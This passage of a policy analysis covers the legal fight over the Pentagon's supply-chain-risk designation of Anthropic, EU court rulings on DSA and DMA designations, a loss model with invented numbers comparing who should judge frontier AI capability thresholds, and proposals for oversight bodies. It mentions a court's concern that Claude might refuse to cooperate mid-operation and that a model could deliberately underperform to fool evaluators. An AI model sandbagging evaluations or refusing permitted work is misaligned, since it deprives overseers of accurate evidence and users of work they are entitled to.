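The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be labelled a "supply chain risk". He also threatened to use a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. On 27 February,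 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond before it acted. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, in which it claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's showing that the company could not access a model after deployment and that the department tested every new version. The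 judge called the claim a "core misunderstanding" that the company could readily have corrected if asked.

The process had other flaws. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, although the department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. Six congressional committees received identical notices that omitted the discussion of less drastic measures the statute required. Secrecy did not justify withholding the evidence, since the government later filed the entire record in public.

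The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute covers risks from "any person", whereas the one in the California case covers risks from an "adversary". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent as well.

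The majority accepted that the department had skipped mandatory steps but called this harmless error. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's rehearing request quotes the majority as saying that a prior hearing "would not have affected" Secretary Hegseth's decision. The California judge had refused to assume that, reasoning that he might have changed his mind with better information, however committed he was.

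The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would be worrying if courts applied it widely, because an official who had made up his mind could skip the hearing by arguing that it would not have changed his decision. The reasoning is easier to defend on these facts, since the majority thought the designation followed from Anthropic's undisputed refusal of a contract term. A capability finding usually rests on test results that the developer could show to be wrong, so a regulator would find it harder to argue that a hearing would have made no difference.

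Steptoe also reports that the majority resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. *Loper Bright* may therefore protect developers less when an agency cites national security, as an agency judging weapons or hacking capabilities probably would.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, an injunction blocks the designation under the first statute, but the designation under the other remains in force (National Law Review, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds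 Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

### Hearings that keep up with new models

One objection to these procedures is that they take longer than a model generation. The Council spent more than a year on MetLife. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case, but 200 days passed between the company's petition and the ruling, according to the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. Within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was preparing its successor. If regulators had to finish a full hearing before they acted, most findings would concern models that the developer had already replaced.

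Deadlines help, and so does holding the hearing in stages. A regulator could work to the following timetable, using the cheap steps for light duties and saving the slower ones for heavy restrictions:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator sends notice, a summary of its case and the test methods |
| 14 | The developer answers in writing |
| 21 | The regulator makes a finding with reasons, and testing and security duties begin |
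| 45 | Outside experts for both sides argue about the disputed results at a hearing |
| 60 | The regulator confirms or withdraws the finding, and may now restrict sales |

The EU Act already lets duties run while the developer argues against them.

A regulator could settle its scoring rules and test design once, inviting every developer to comment before it used them, and then limit each hearing to the model in question. The Supreme Court accepted this approach for disability benefits in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It allowed officials to decide by general rule which kinds of jobs existed in the economy, and to use the individual hearing for the claimant's own abilities.

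Even 60 days may be longer than the gap between two models. A finding should therefore carry over to close successors, as orders under the FRONTIER Act would, unless the developer shows that the new model differs in a way that matters. The developer would have to show this quickly, but it would already have the earlier results to compare.

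## How courts have reviewed designations of platforms and gatekeepers

No EU court appears to have ruled on a designation under the AI Act. The closest precedents are cases about large online services under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which use a similar method. Under both laws, the European Commission places a company or its service in a regulated class once it passes numerical thresholds. Several companies have challenged these decisions in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Commission has won most of the cases so far.

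### Two laws that designate by number

The DSA governs how online services deal with illegal content and other harms. Its most prominent rules apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Four months after the Commission notifies a service of its designation, the service must assess and reduce the risks it creates, pay for yearly outside audits and give researchers access to data. A company can dispute the number of users or argue that its service isn't a platform, but it cannot avoid these rules by showing that the service is harmless.

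The DMA is closer to the AI Act because it does allow a rebuttal. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must meet three requirements, and the law presumes each one from numbers:

| Requirement | When the law presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states |
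| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach customers | The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | The service passed both user tests in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission and may argue that it should "exceptionally" escape designation. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide. The AI Act's compute presumption works the same way, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

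### Disputes over the count

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and hosts other sellers through a "Partner Programme". The Commission designated it under the DSA on 25 April 2023, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando replied that only the Partner Programme was a platform and that the programme reached about 30 million people a month, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* (2025). That figure would have put Zalando well below the threshold.

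The General Court ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando’s status as very large online platform under DSA*, Zalando could not separate the users who had seen partners' content from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. This is sensible because someone who buys Zalando's own shoes may have scrolled past a partner's on the same page, and only Zalando could have kept track of this. The court also held that a company can exercise some control over what its partners upload and still count as an intermediary under the DSA, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

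Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was applying the law unevenly because there was no common method for counting users. This complaint matters most for services near the threshold. When the Commission designated the games platform Roblox in August 2026, the company had declared 46.6 million users, only 1.6 million above the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. If Roblox had overcounted by about 3.5%, it should not have been designated.

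A company may also discover such a mistake too late to have its designation annulled. The Commission designated Stripchat, a pornography site, on 20 December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025. Its operator still asked the court to annul the original decision, arguing that new user data showed the site should never have been designated (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The General Court had rejected this argument by mid-October 2026. PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* reports that the Commission was entitled to rely on the information available when it made the decision.

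Both rulings would matter to an AI developer near the compute threshold. Compute spent on failed experiments and safety testing doesn't count towards the total, but a developer that kept no separate records of it might be unable to prove how much to subtract. A developer that overestimated its compute, perhaps by the 30% that the guidelines allow, probably couldn't overturn a designation by producing a better estimate afterwards.

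### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon challenged the DSA's threshold as unlawful but did not contest its own user numbers. According to a case analysis by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a research project at Columbia University, Amazon asked the court to declare Article 33(1), which sets the designation criteria, illegal. Amazon claimed that the law interfered with several fundamental rights, including the freedom to run a business and the protection of confidential information. It also argued that equal treatment required the law to distinguish online shops from social networks, because a shop does not endanger society in the way a social network can.

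The General Court dismissed Amazon's case on 19 November 2025, 31 months after the designation. It accepted that the DSA's duties could interfere with Amazon's rights but found the interference justified, according to BEUC (2025), a European consumer group that supported the Commission in court. On equal treatment, the judges accepted that very large marketplaces can also create systemic risks, for instance by exposing huge numbers of people to illegal products. They asked only whether lawmakers had made an obvious error in where they drew the line. Amazon told AFP that it intended to appeal (*EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025)).

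A court would probably show the same deference to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although a developer challenging it would have a better argument than Amazon did. A marketplace's user count, such as 45 million, directly measures how far a harm could spread, while training compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. The Act tells the Commission to update the threshold as technology develops, so a developer could argue that a threshold that was reasonable in 2024 had become arbitrary because it had not been updated. A court might find that more persuasive than an attack on lawmakers' original choice.

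### What it takes to rebut the presumption

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, brought the first case testing the DMA presumption after the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023. Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA* reports that the company thought the Commission had overestimated its position in Europe. ByteDance argued that its high market value came mostly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a challenger whose users also spent time on rival apps. The General Court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024. It accepted that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, was a fair sign of its financial strength, and found that TikTok had grown quickly despite competing products from larger companies.

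The standard of proof is the most important part of the ruling for AI. The company bears the burden, and its arguments must be able to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. The EU General Court applied this standard again in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* on 3 June 2026, while ByteDance's appeal was still pending.

Meta was challenging the designation of Messenger, its chat service. It first argued that Messenger was only the chat function of Facebook. The court disagreed, partly because most people used Messenger through a separate mobile app. Meta then tried to show that Messenger was not an important gateway, and its evidence failed point by point:

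- Meta said that 73% of people used more than one messaging service. The figure came from Germany in 2021, so it did not describe the EU as a whole, and Meta had no data on how much time people spent on each service.
- Meta said that businesses and consumers had 67 million conversations a day by email in 2020, compared with at most 5 million on Messenger. The court thought the services too different to compare, because people can email users of any provider but cannot use Messenger to reach people on other services.
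- Meta objected that the Commission had estimated the number of business users from a single week in 2020. The data came from Meta itself, and it had offered nothing better.
- Meta said that separate designations would discourage companies from adding features. The court replied that innovation was not among the designation criteria.

The judges also refused to consider a document that Meta had not shown the Commission, because a company has to submit its rebuttal evidence during the Commission's procedure. That rule could be harsh for AI developers if they had to argue their case before training, because results from the finished model would come too late to show that the Commission had been wrong to reject their arguments.

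But the standard for AI might be different, because the court based its standard on two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The AI Act's article on rebuttals contains only "exceptionally", and "manifestly" comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, so a developer could argue for a lower standard. The Commission could answer that the AI Act requires the developer to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, which takes more than casting doubt.

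### Services that met the numbers and stayed out

Rebuttals have succeeded before the Commission. On the day it designated ByteDance and Meta, it accepted that Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's internet browser were not important gateways, although they met the thresholds. It also opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, because their owners had raised serious enough doubts. In February 2024, about five months later, the Commission decided not to designate any of these four.

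Size relative to competitors helps explain these results. The DMA's preamble lets the Commission consider how far a service exceeds the user thresholds and how important the service is given the overall scale of that kind of service. Bing had more than 45 million European users, but Google handled the great majority of searches. A developer whose model trails the leaders could make a similar argument under the AI Act, whose test for high-impact capabilities is also relative.

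The Commission has some freedom to treat similar-looking services differently. When Meta pointed to Gmail and Outlook, the General Court ruled that Meta had not shown those services were comparable beyond belonging to the same category and having many users. A developer seeking to rely on an exception granted to a rival would need details of the rival's case, which the Commission may not have published.

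The DMA also allows the Commission to designate services that fall below its user thresholds, much as the AI Act allows it to designate models below the compute threshold. In April 2024 the Commission designated iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, although it had slightly fewer end users than the threshold. The number of business users exceeded its threshold elevenfold, and the Commission found that both groups were locked in. None of the rulings described here reviewed a designation made without the presumption, so they give little indication of how closely a court would examine an overall assessment of an AI model.

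### Two defeats for the Commission

Meta won the other half of its case, on Facebook Marketplace. Businesses often sold goods there through personal profiles, so the Commission used a proxy to identify them. It treated users as "power sellers" if they posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80% of them in one category. By that proxy, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, ten times the threshold.

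On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited users to 20 listings per category per month. No power sellers, as the Commission defined them, could remain after that. Meta had announced the change in advance and reported it again once it took effect. Yet the Commission described the cap in its decision as a future limitation and noted only that some users "could still be considered business users", depending on the facts. It also said that the relevant period was the last three financial years.

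The General Court annulled this part of the decision. It held that the three-year period applies to the user thresholds, but that the Commission has to classify a service as it stands on the day of the decision. It also found that the Commission had failed to explain how Marketplace could still have business users when the Commission's own proxy showed none. The court did not rule that Marketplace was outside the DMA, and a better-reasoned decision might have been upheld.

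AI regulators could easily repeat this mistake, since they depend on proxies and models change often. Suppose a model falls below the compute threshold, but the Commission designates it because it scored 70 on an autonomy test with a cutoff of 60. A month before the designation, the developer had replaced the model with a version that scores 55. A court following the Marketplace ruling would expect the Commission to address the new version. The Commission might reply that a few hours of further training restore the old score, which could be a good reason, but it would have to appear in the decision.

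The Commission's other defeat concerned the yearly supervisory fee it can charge the largest services under the DSA provisions reproduced in the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) gives the fee as 0.05% of worldwide net income, the legal maximum. Each service's share depends on its number of users, so the Commission's November 2023 decisions fixing the fees set out a common method for estimating users.

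Meta and TikTok sued, and the General Court annulled the fee decisions on 10 September 2025. The Commission had set the method, an essential part of the fee calculation, in implementing decisions, but the DSA required a delegated act, which lawmakers can block. The court let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected this, so the companies got no immediate refund.

This ruling came a week after Zalando's. Together, the two rulings allow the Commission to designate a platform without a common counting method, but it must use the right kind of legal act to impose one. The AI Act raises the same issue. It empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how developers measure compute, but for now the method is in non-binding guidelines. A designation that treated those guidelines as binding would be open to challenge. The interim powers that the Commission gave itself in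 its 2026 implementing regulation might be too, and CCIA Europe objected to them on similar grounds.

### Trying to suspend the duties

Suing the Commission does not suspend a designation. A company that wants relief in the meantime must show that it has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs its interests against the public's.

On 27 September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the DSA to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site, because the archive might reveal confidential information that Amazon could never make secret again. He refused to suspend its duty to offer customers recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious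 and irreparable harm. But he put the public interest first, because a suspension could delay the DSA's aims for several years and Amazon had not shown that its existence or long-term development was at stake.

ByteDance asked the EU's General Court to suspend its designation as a gatekeeper, arguing that complying with the Digital Markets Act would expose strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown a real risk of disclosure or of irreparable harm.

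An AI developer would struggle to do better against an ordinary designation. Most of its new duties would be testing, security work and confidential reports to the AI Office, which are expensive but reveal little to rivals. The developer would have a stronger case for suspending an order to withdraw a model, since customers might leave for good, but the public interest against suspension would also be greater if the Commission had evidence of a serious danger.

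### Limits on what a company can challenge

The Commission had designated Apple as a gatekeeper for its App Store and for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple argued that the duty to let other companies' products work with iOS violated its right to property. On 8 July 2026, the EU General Court ruled in *Apple Inc. v European Commission* that Apple could not raise this argument in a challenge to its designation. The designation rests on the article that defines gatekeepers, whereas the duty comes from a separate article that takes effect after designation.

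Amazon was able to raise fundamental rights arguments because it challenged the designation criteria themselves. An AI developer would therefore do better to challenge Article 51 of the AI Act, which defines the class, than the articles that list the duties. A developer that objected only to a particular duty might have to wait until the Commission took action against it for non-compliance.

Apple also challenged the Commission's finding that iMessage was a type of service the DMA covers, although the Commission had not designated iMessage. The General Court refused to consider this challenge because the classification alone imposed no duties (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*, 2026). Similarly, if the Commission granted a developer an exception but wrote in its reasons that the model had dangerous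 capabilities, the developer might be unable to challenge that remark, even if the remark hurt its reputation.

Apple also argued unsuccessfully that its five app stores for different devices should be counted separately. Only the iPhone store met the user thresholds on its own. The court agreed with the Commission that the five stores formed a single service because they all connect app developers with users. Similar disputes could arise over AI models that share a training run but have different names.

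### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, its first designation of an AI chatbot. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026, more than three times the designation threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

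The legal basis is less obvious than the number, because many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' queries "including by searching the web", as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites the DSA's definition of a search engine, which covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites".

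Commentators differ on whether the designation covers those conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes it to cover only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. She adds that the platform label would have brought protection from some legal liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

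A challenge by OpenAI would have to focus on how its service is classified. Unlike Zalando, OpenAI reports its search users separately, and they alone exceed the threshold. The General Court looked at how people actually used Messenger, and the same approach would probably help the Commission on web searches, but less clearly on ordinary chat.

No challenge appears to have become public by late November 2026. A company has two months and ten days to sue, so OpenAI's deadline would have fallen around 10 November, but notices of new cases take time to appear. Stripchat's operator sued on 29 February 2024, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's notice of the case, *Technius v Commission* (2024), was published in mid-May.

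The designation depends on the number of users rather than on capability, so it would apply equally to a much weaker chatbot with as many users. It does not put the underlying model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, and it may lighten some duties under that Act. Under the Act's preamble, a model built into a designated search engine is presumed to meet the corresponding duties if its operator manages the risks under the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Coaching a novice through making a weapon would be a strong candidate for that exception.

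### From counting users to judging capability

In all these cases, the Commission and the companies argued about facts that someone could in principle count. Even in Zalando's dispute, better records would have revealed the true answer. By contrast, the Commission would have to infer from tests whether a model can help a novice make a weapon.

EU courts allow the Commission discretion on technical questions, within limits. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a blocked merger, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Commission lost because its evidence for how the merged company would behave was not convincing enough.

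Under that test, judges could review a decision without determining what the model can do. They could ask whether the Commission's testers examined the current version, and whether the decision mentioned that a different scoring rule gave a different result. A regulator that cited only the highest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have difficulty answering the second question. Judges could still uphold a careful decision that was wrong about the model, since they have no tests of their own.

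The courts are also slow:

| Case | Commission's decision | General Court's ruling | Months between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 | Upheld |
| Meta and TikTok fees | November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 | Annulled, with effects kept for up to a year |
| Zalando | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 | Upheld |
| Amazon | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 | Upheld |
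| Meta (Messenger and Marketplace) | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 | Upheld for Messenger, annulled for Marketplace |
| Apple | September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 | Upheld for the App Store and iOS |
| Stripchat | December 2023 | By October 2026 | About 34 | Upheld |

ByteDance's case was quicker because the court used an expedited procedure. Appeals add time, and by June 2026 ByteDance's had lasted longer than the original case. Most developers would have replaced a model before even the fastest of these rulings. They could still have a reason to continue a case, because an annulment cancels a decision from the start, while a repeal by the Commission only ends it for the future. The court let Meta pursue its claim over Marketplace for that reason. An annulment can also support a claim for damages.

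The Commission withdrew the designations of Marketplace and Stripchat before the court had granted either platform relief. Marketplace's ended in April 2025, after Meta made further changes to the service, and Stripchat's a month later, after its user numbers fell. AI developers have less chance of leaving the class this way, because the compute used to train a model, unlike a platform's user count, never falls. A developer would have to show that its model had fallen behind the leading models or that the Commission had raised the threshold. If it had already failed to rebut the compute presumption, the reassessment procedure might not be open to it.

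## Choosing and combining deciders: a worked comparison

Each of the four possible deciders does well on some of the five yardsticks and badly on others:

| Yardstick | Developer | Regulator | Outside evaluator or certifier | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Holds the weights, test logs and unreleased versions | Can demand documents and run tests in the EU, with about 40 safety staff | Usually gets what the developer allows | Works mostly from public evidence |
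| Conflict of interest | Strongest, and it often writes the threshold too | Sells no models but faces political pressure | May depend on the developer for fees or access | Members may not work for developers, but their employers may test for them |
| Speed | Days | Probably months in a contested EU case | Often needs 20 business days or more, and may get four | Needs 31 of 60 votes, then a two-week wait that the AI Office can extend |
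| Fairness to the developer | Cannot treat itself unfairly | Owes notice, reasons and court review, except in some emergencies | Has no agreed standard for what counts as enough testing | Imposes no duties, so a mistake costs the developer little |
| Handling of uncertainty | Has applied different rules to different dangers | Can presume danger from compute | Can show that an ability exists more easily than that it doesn't | Needs only a reason to suspect |

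Whether a certifier's greater independence is worth a two-month wait depends on how often each decider is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. The table doesn't settle the question, but a small calculation can show how both affect the answer.

### A loss model with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the error rates. Suppose that 20% of the models that come up for judgement have crossed the threshold, so *p* = 0.2. A miss costs *M* = 100 units and a false alarm costs *F* = 10. If the decider correctly flags a model but takes time, each month in which people use it without extra safeguards costs *D* = 5. Each decider has a miss rate *m*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a delay of *d* months. The average loss per model is

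Loss = *p* × [*m* × *M* + (1 − *m*) × *d* × *D*] + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

The square brackets contain the loss when the model has crossed the threshold, and the last term is the loss when it hasn't. For the certifier, misses add 15 on average (15% of 100), and the two-month wait adds 8.5 (85% of 10). Only a fifth of models have crossed, so the total of 23.5 is multiplied by 0.2 to give 4.7. False alarms add 0.8, so the overall loss is 5.5.

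| Decider | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Delay (months) | Loss if a month costs 5 | Loss if a month costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | 5% | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Regulator | 15% | 15% | 4 | 7.6 | 17.8 |
| Certifier | 15% | 10% | 2 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| Panel | 20% | 10% | 1 | 5.6 | 8.0 |

When a month of delay is given the lower weight, the certifier and the panel score almost the same, and the regulator comes last although it misses no more models than the certifier. At the higher weight, the developer comes first because it acts immediately, even though it misses twice as many models as the certifier or the regulator. The developer overtakes the certifier when a month of delay counts for more than about 7.6 units.

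A lawmaker could also treat every model as having crossed the threshold, without judging each one. That would cost 8.0, all of it from false alarms, and without further evidence the cost rule for doubtful cases would lead to this choice. The slow regulator does only slightly better than this when the cost of delay is low, and far worse when it is high.

### Adding a second decider

Suppose the developer rules at once and the certifier reviews every finding of "not crossed". Of 100 models that have crossed, the developer catches 70 immediately. If the two make errors independently, the certifier catches 85% of the other 30 two months later, leaving 4.5 missed. False alarms rise to 14.5%, because the certifier wrongly flags some harmless models that the developer had cleared. The loss falls to about 2.6, less than half that of the best single decider. Even if a month of delay counts as a loss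 of 20, the overall loss is only about 4.1, because the developer catches most dangerous models immediately.

The combination works because either party can trigger the duties. If both had to agree, the duties would not apply to a model that either one missed, and the loss would be about 9.3, higher than for either one alone.

The result also depends heavily on the certifier's independence. If the certifier works from the developer's data and catches only half of the developer's misses, the loss is about 4.5 and half of the benefit is gone. Adding a third reviewer that reads the same data doesn't necessarily help. If that reviewer takes another month, raises false alarms on 10% of the harmless models still cleared, and catches half of the remaining misses, the loss is 3.9. If it catches none of them, the loss rises to 5.1, because it adds only delay and more false alarms.

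A reviewer can correct a miss only by learning something the first decider didn't know. If the model failed because the developer's testers used weak prompts, a careful reader of their logs will also conclude that it failed. A second team with its own prompts, tools and access to the weights might get a different answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* accordingly recommends that auditors define their own metrics and criteria rather than validate the company's. Martino Lena points out a different kind of dependence, since extra experts may still grade a model against standards that its developer set, and more testing would not change those standards.

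The two evaluations can't be completely independent, because some models are harder to judge and a model that deliberately underperforms could fool both teams. The benefit of a careful second evaluation probably lies between the two figures.

With these numbers, having the certifier review every negative finding is also not worthwhile if fewer than about 4% of models have crossed the threshold, because the harm from its false alarms exceeds the harm it prevents by catching missed crossings. This is another reason to use compute as a first filter.

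### Combinations in existing and draft law

In the EU's sequence of notification, alert and designation, the duties for models above the compute threshold apply while the developer argues for an exception. In the loss model, this removes the loss from the regulator's four-month delay and cuts its total from 7.6 to 4.2, before counting the burden the duties place on harmless models in the meantime. If the duties are testing and paperwork, that burden is probably smaller than the reduction in loss.

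Below the threshold, the sequence depends on someone noticing the model. A panel alert can help because the members can base it on their own tests instead of the developer's data. The alert alone triggers nothing, so after an alert the Commission must be persuaded as well as the panel, which is the weak way to combine them. The Commission can also designate a model without an alert, which partly fixes this. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such teams could let the Commission see directly how hard the developer's testers tried.

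American state law pairs the developer's finding with outside checking. Ziosi traces this approach to an earlier California report on frontier AI policy, which called it "trust but verify". Illinois will add a yearly audit from 2028. Suppose, generously, that the auditor judged every model the developer had cleared and could overrule the developer. A yearly audit would reach a missed model after about six months on average, and the loss would be 3.6 with independent evidence or 5.1 with the developer's data. The Illinois auditor will instead check whether the company complied, so the benefit could be much smaller.

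Court control mainly guards against false alarms. Suppose a judge reviews each of the regulator's "crossed" findings without adding delay, and throws out half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 10, the overall loss rises from 7.6 to 8.4, because the judge's mistakes let some dangerous models through. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 50, as it might when the finding takes a product off the market, the overall loss falls from 12.4 to 10.8. Advance approval by a judge, as in Anthropic's October draft, therefore makes more sense for a shutdown than for an order to test. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act first and brings in the courts after a final order, which suits a danger that grows daily.

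### Proposals for a dedicated oversight body

The US government's interventions in the summer of 2026 persuaded several heads of AI companies that a permanent arrangement would be better. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about cybersecurity had twice led officials to improvise regulation, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios found that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models.

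Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, gives the most detailed plan for a new testing body. This standards body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. It would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that scored highly enough would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

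British MPs proposed a different division of the work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants a separate regulator to enforce those decisions.

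Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes who would do what.

| Proposal | Who sets the line | Who gathers the evidence | Who can stop a model |
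|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The standards body, through benchmarks it updates perhaps every quarter | The standards body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | Nobody at first; later, failing the test would keep a model off the American market |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Ministers | The AI Security Institute and independent evaluators | A new regulator |
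| Amodei | Legislation, in outline | Government agencies or licensed outside testers | The government |

Hassabis's plan would put more of the work in one organisation than the British plan would. That would save time, but the people who wrote a benchmark would also judge whether the benchmark had worked. The British plan would keep the value judgement about risk with elected politicians, but it would need three institutions to cooperate, and companies could exploit any disagreement among them.

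Hassabis wants the body to develop its tests with the laboratories at first and later to create its own, which the laboratories would not have seen. If the body could recruit good enough testers, this would make the evidence more independent, moving the system from something like the 4.5 case towards the 2.6 case. Industry would supply most of the body's money. A common fund was one part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but regulators there also checked the auditors' work.

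Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, so a company might, unusually, want its model to reach the benchmark scores for classification. The company would still have a reason to hide a dangerous ability in the test that followed.

The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes two objections. Critics fear that the plan would leave Washington in control and make that control easier to use. The other objection is that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models, although his rules would cover models from every country.

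Amodei wanted a stronger public authority from the start. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he argued in June for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency able to block or withdraw models, with the FAA as the example. The November outline extends risk assessment to internal training and use, as InfoCom reports. It also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a more capable model to improve later ones. The wait gives reviewers time during which the danger from that use can't grow. Anthropic, the proposal's sponsor, plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days.

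The Trump administration considered something similar. *AI Briefing* (2026), from the American law firm Faegre Drinker, cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator like FINRA. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial markets. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that by late September the three companies planned to set up a FINRA-style body themselves. Without a government supervisor, such a body would be closer to joint self-judgement than to FINRA.

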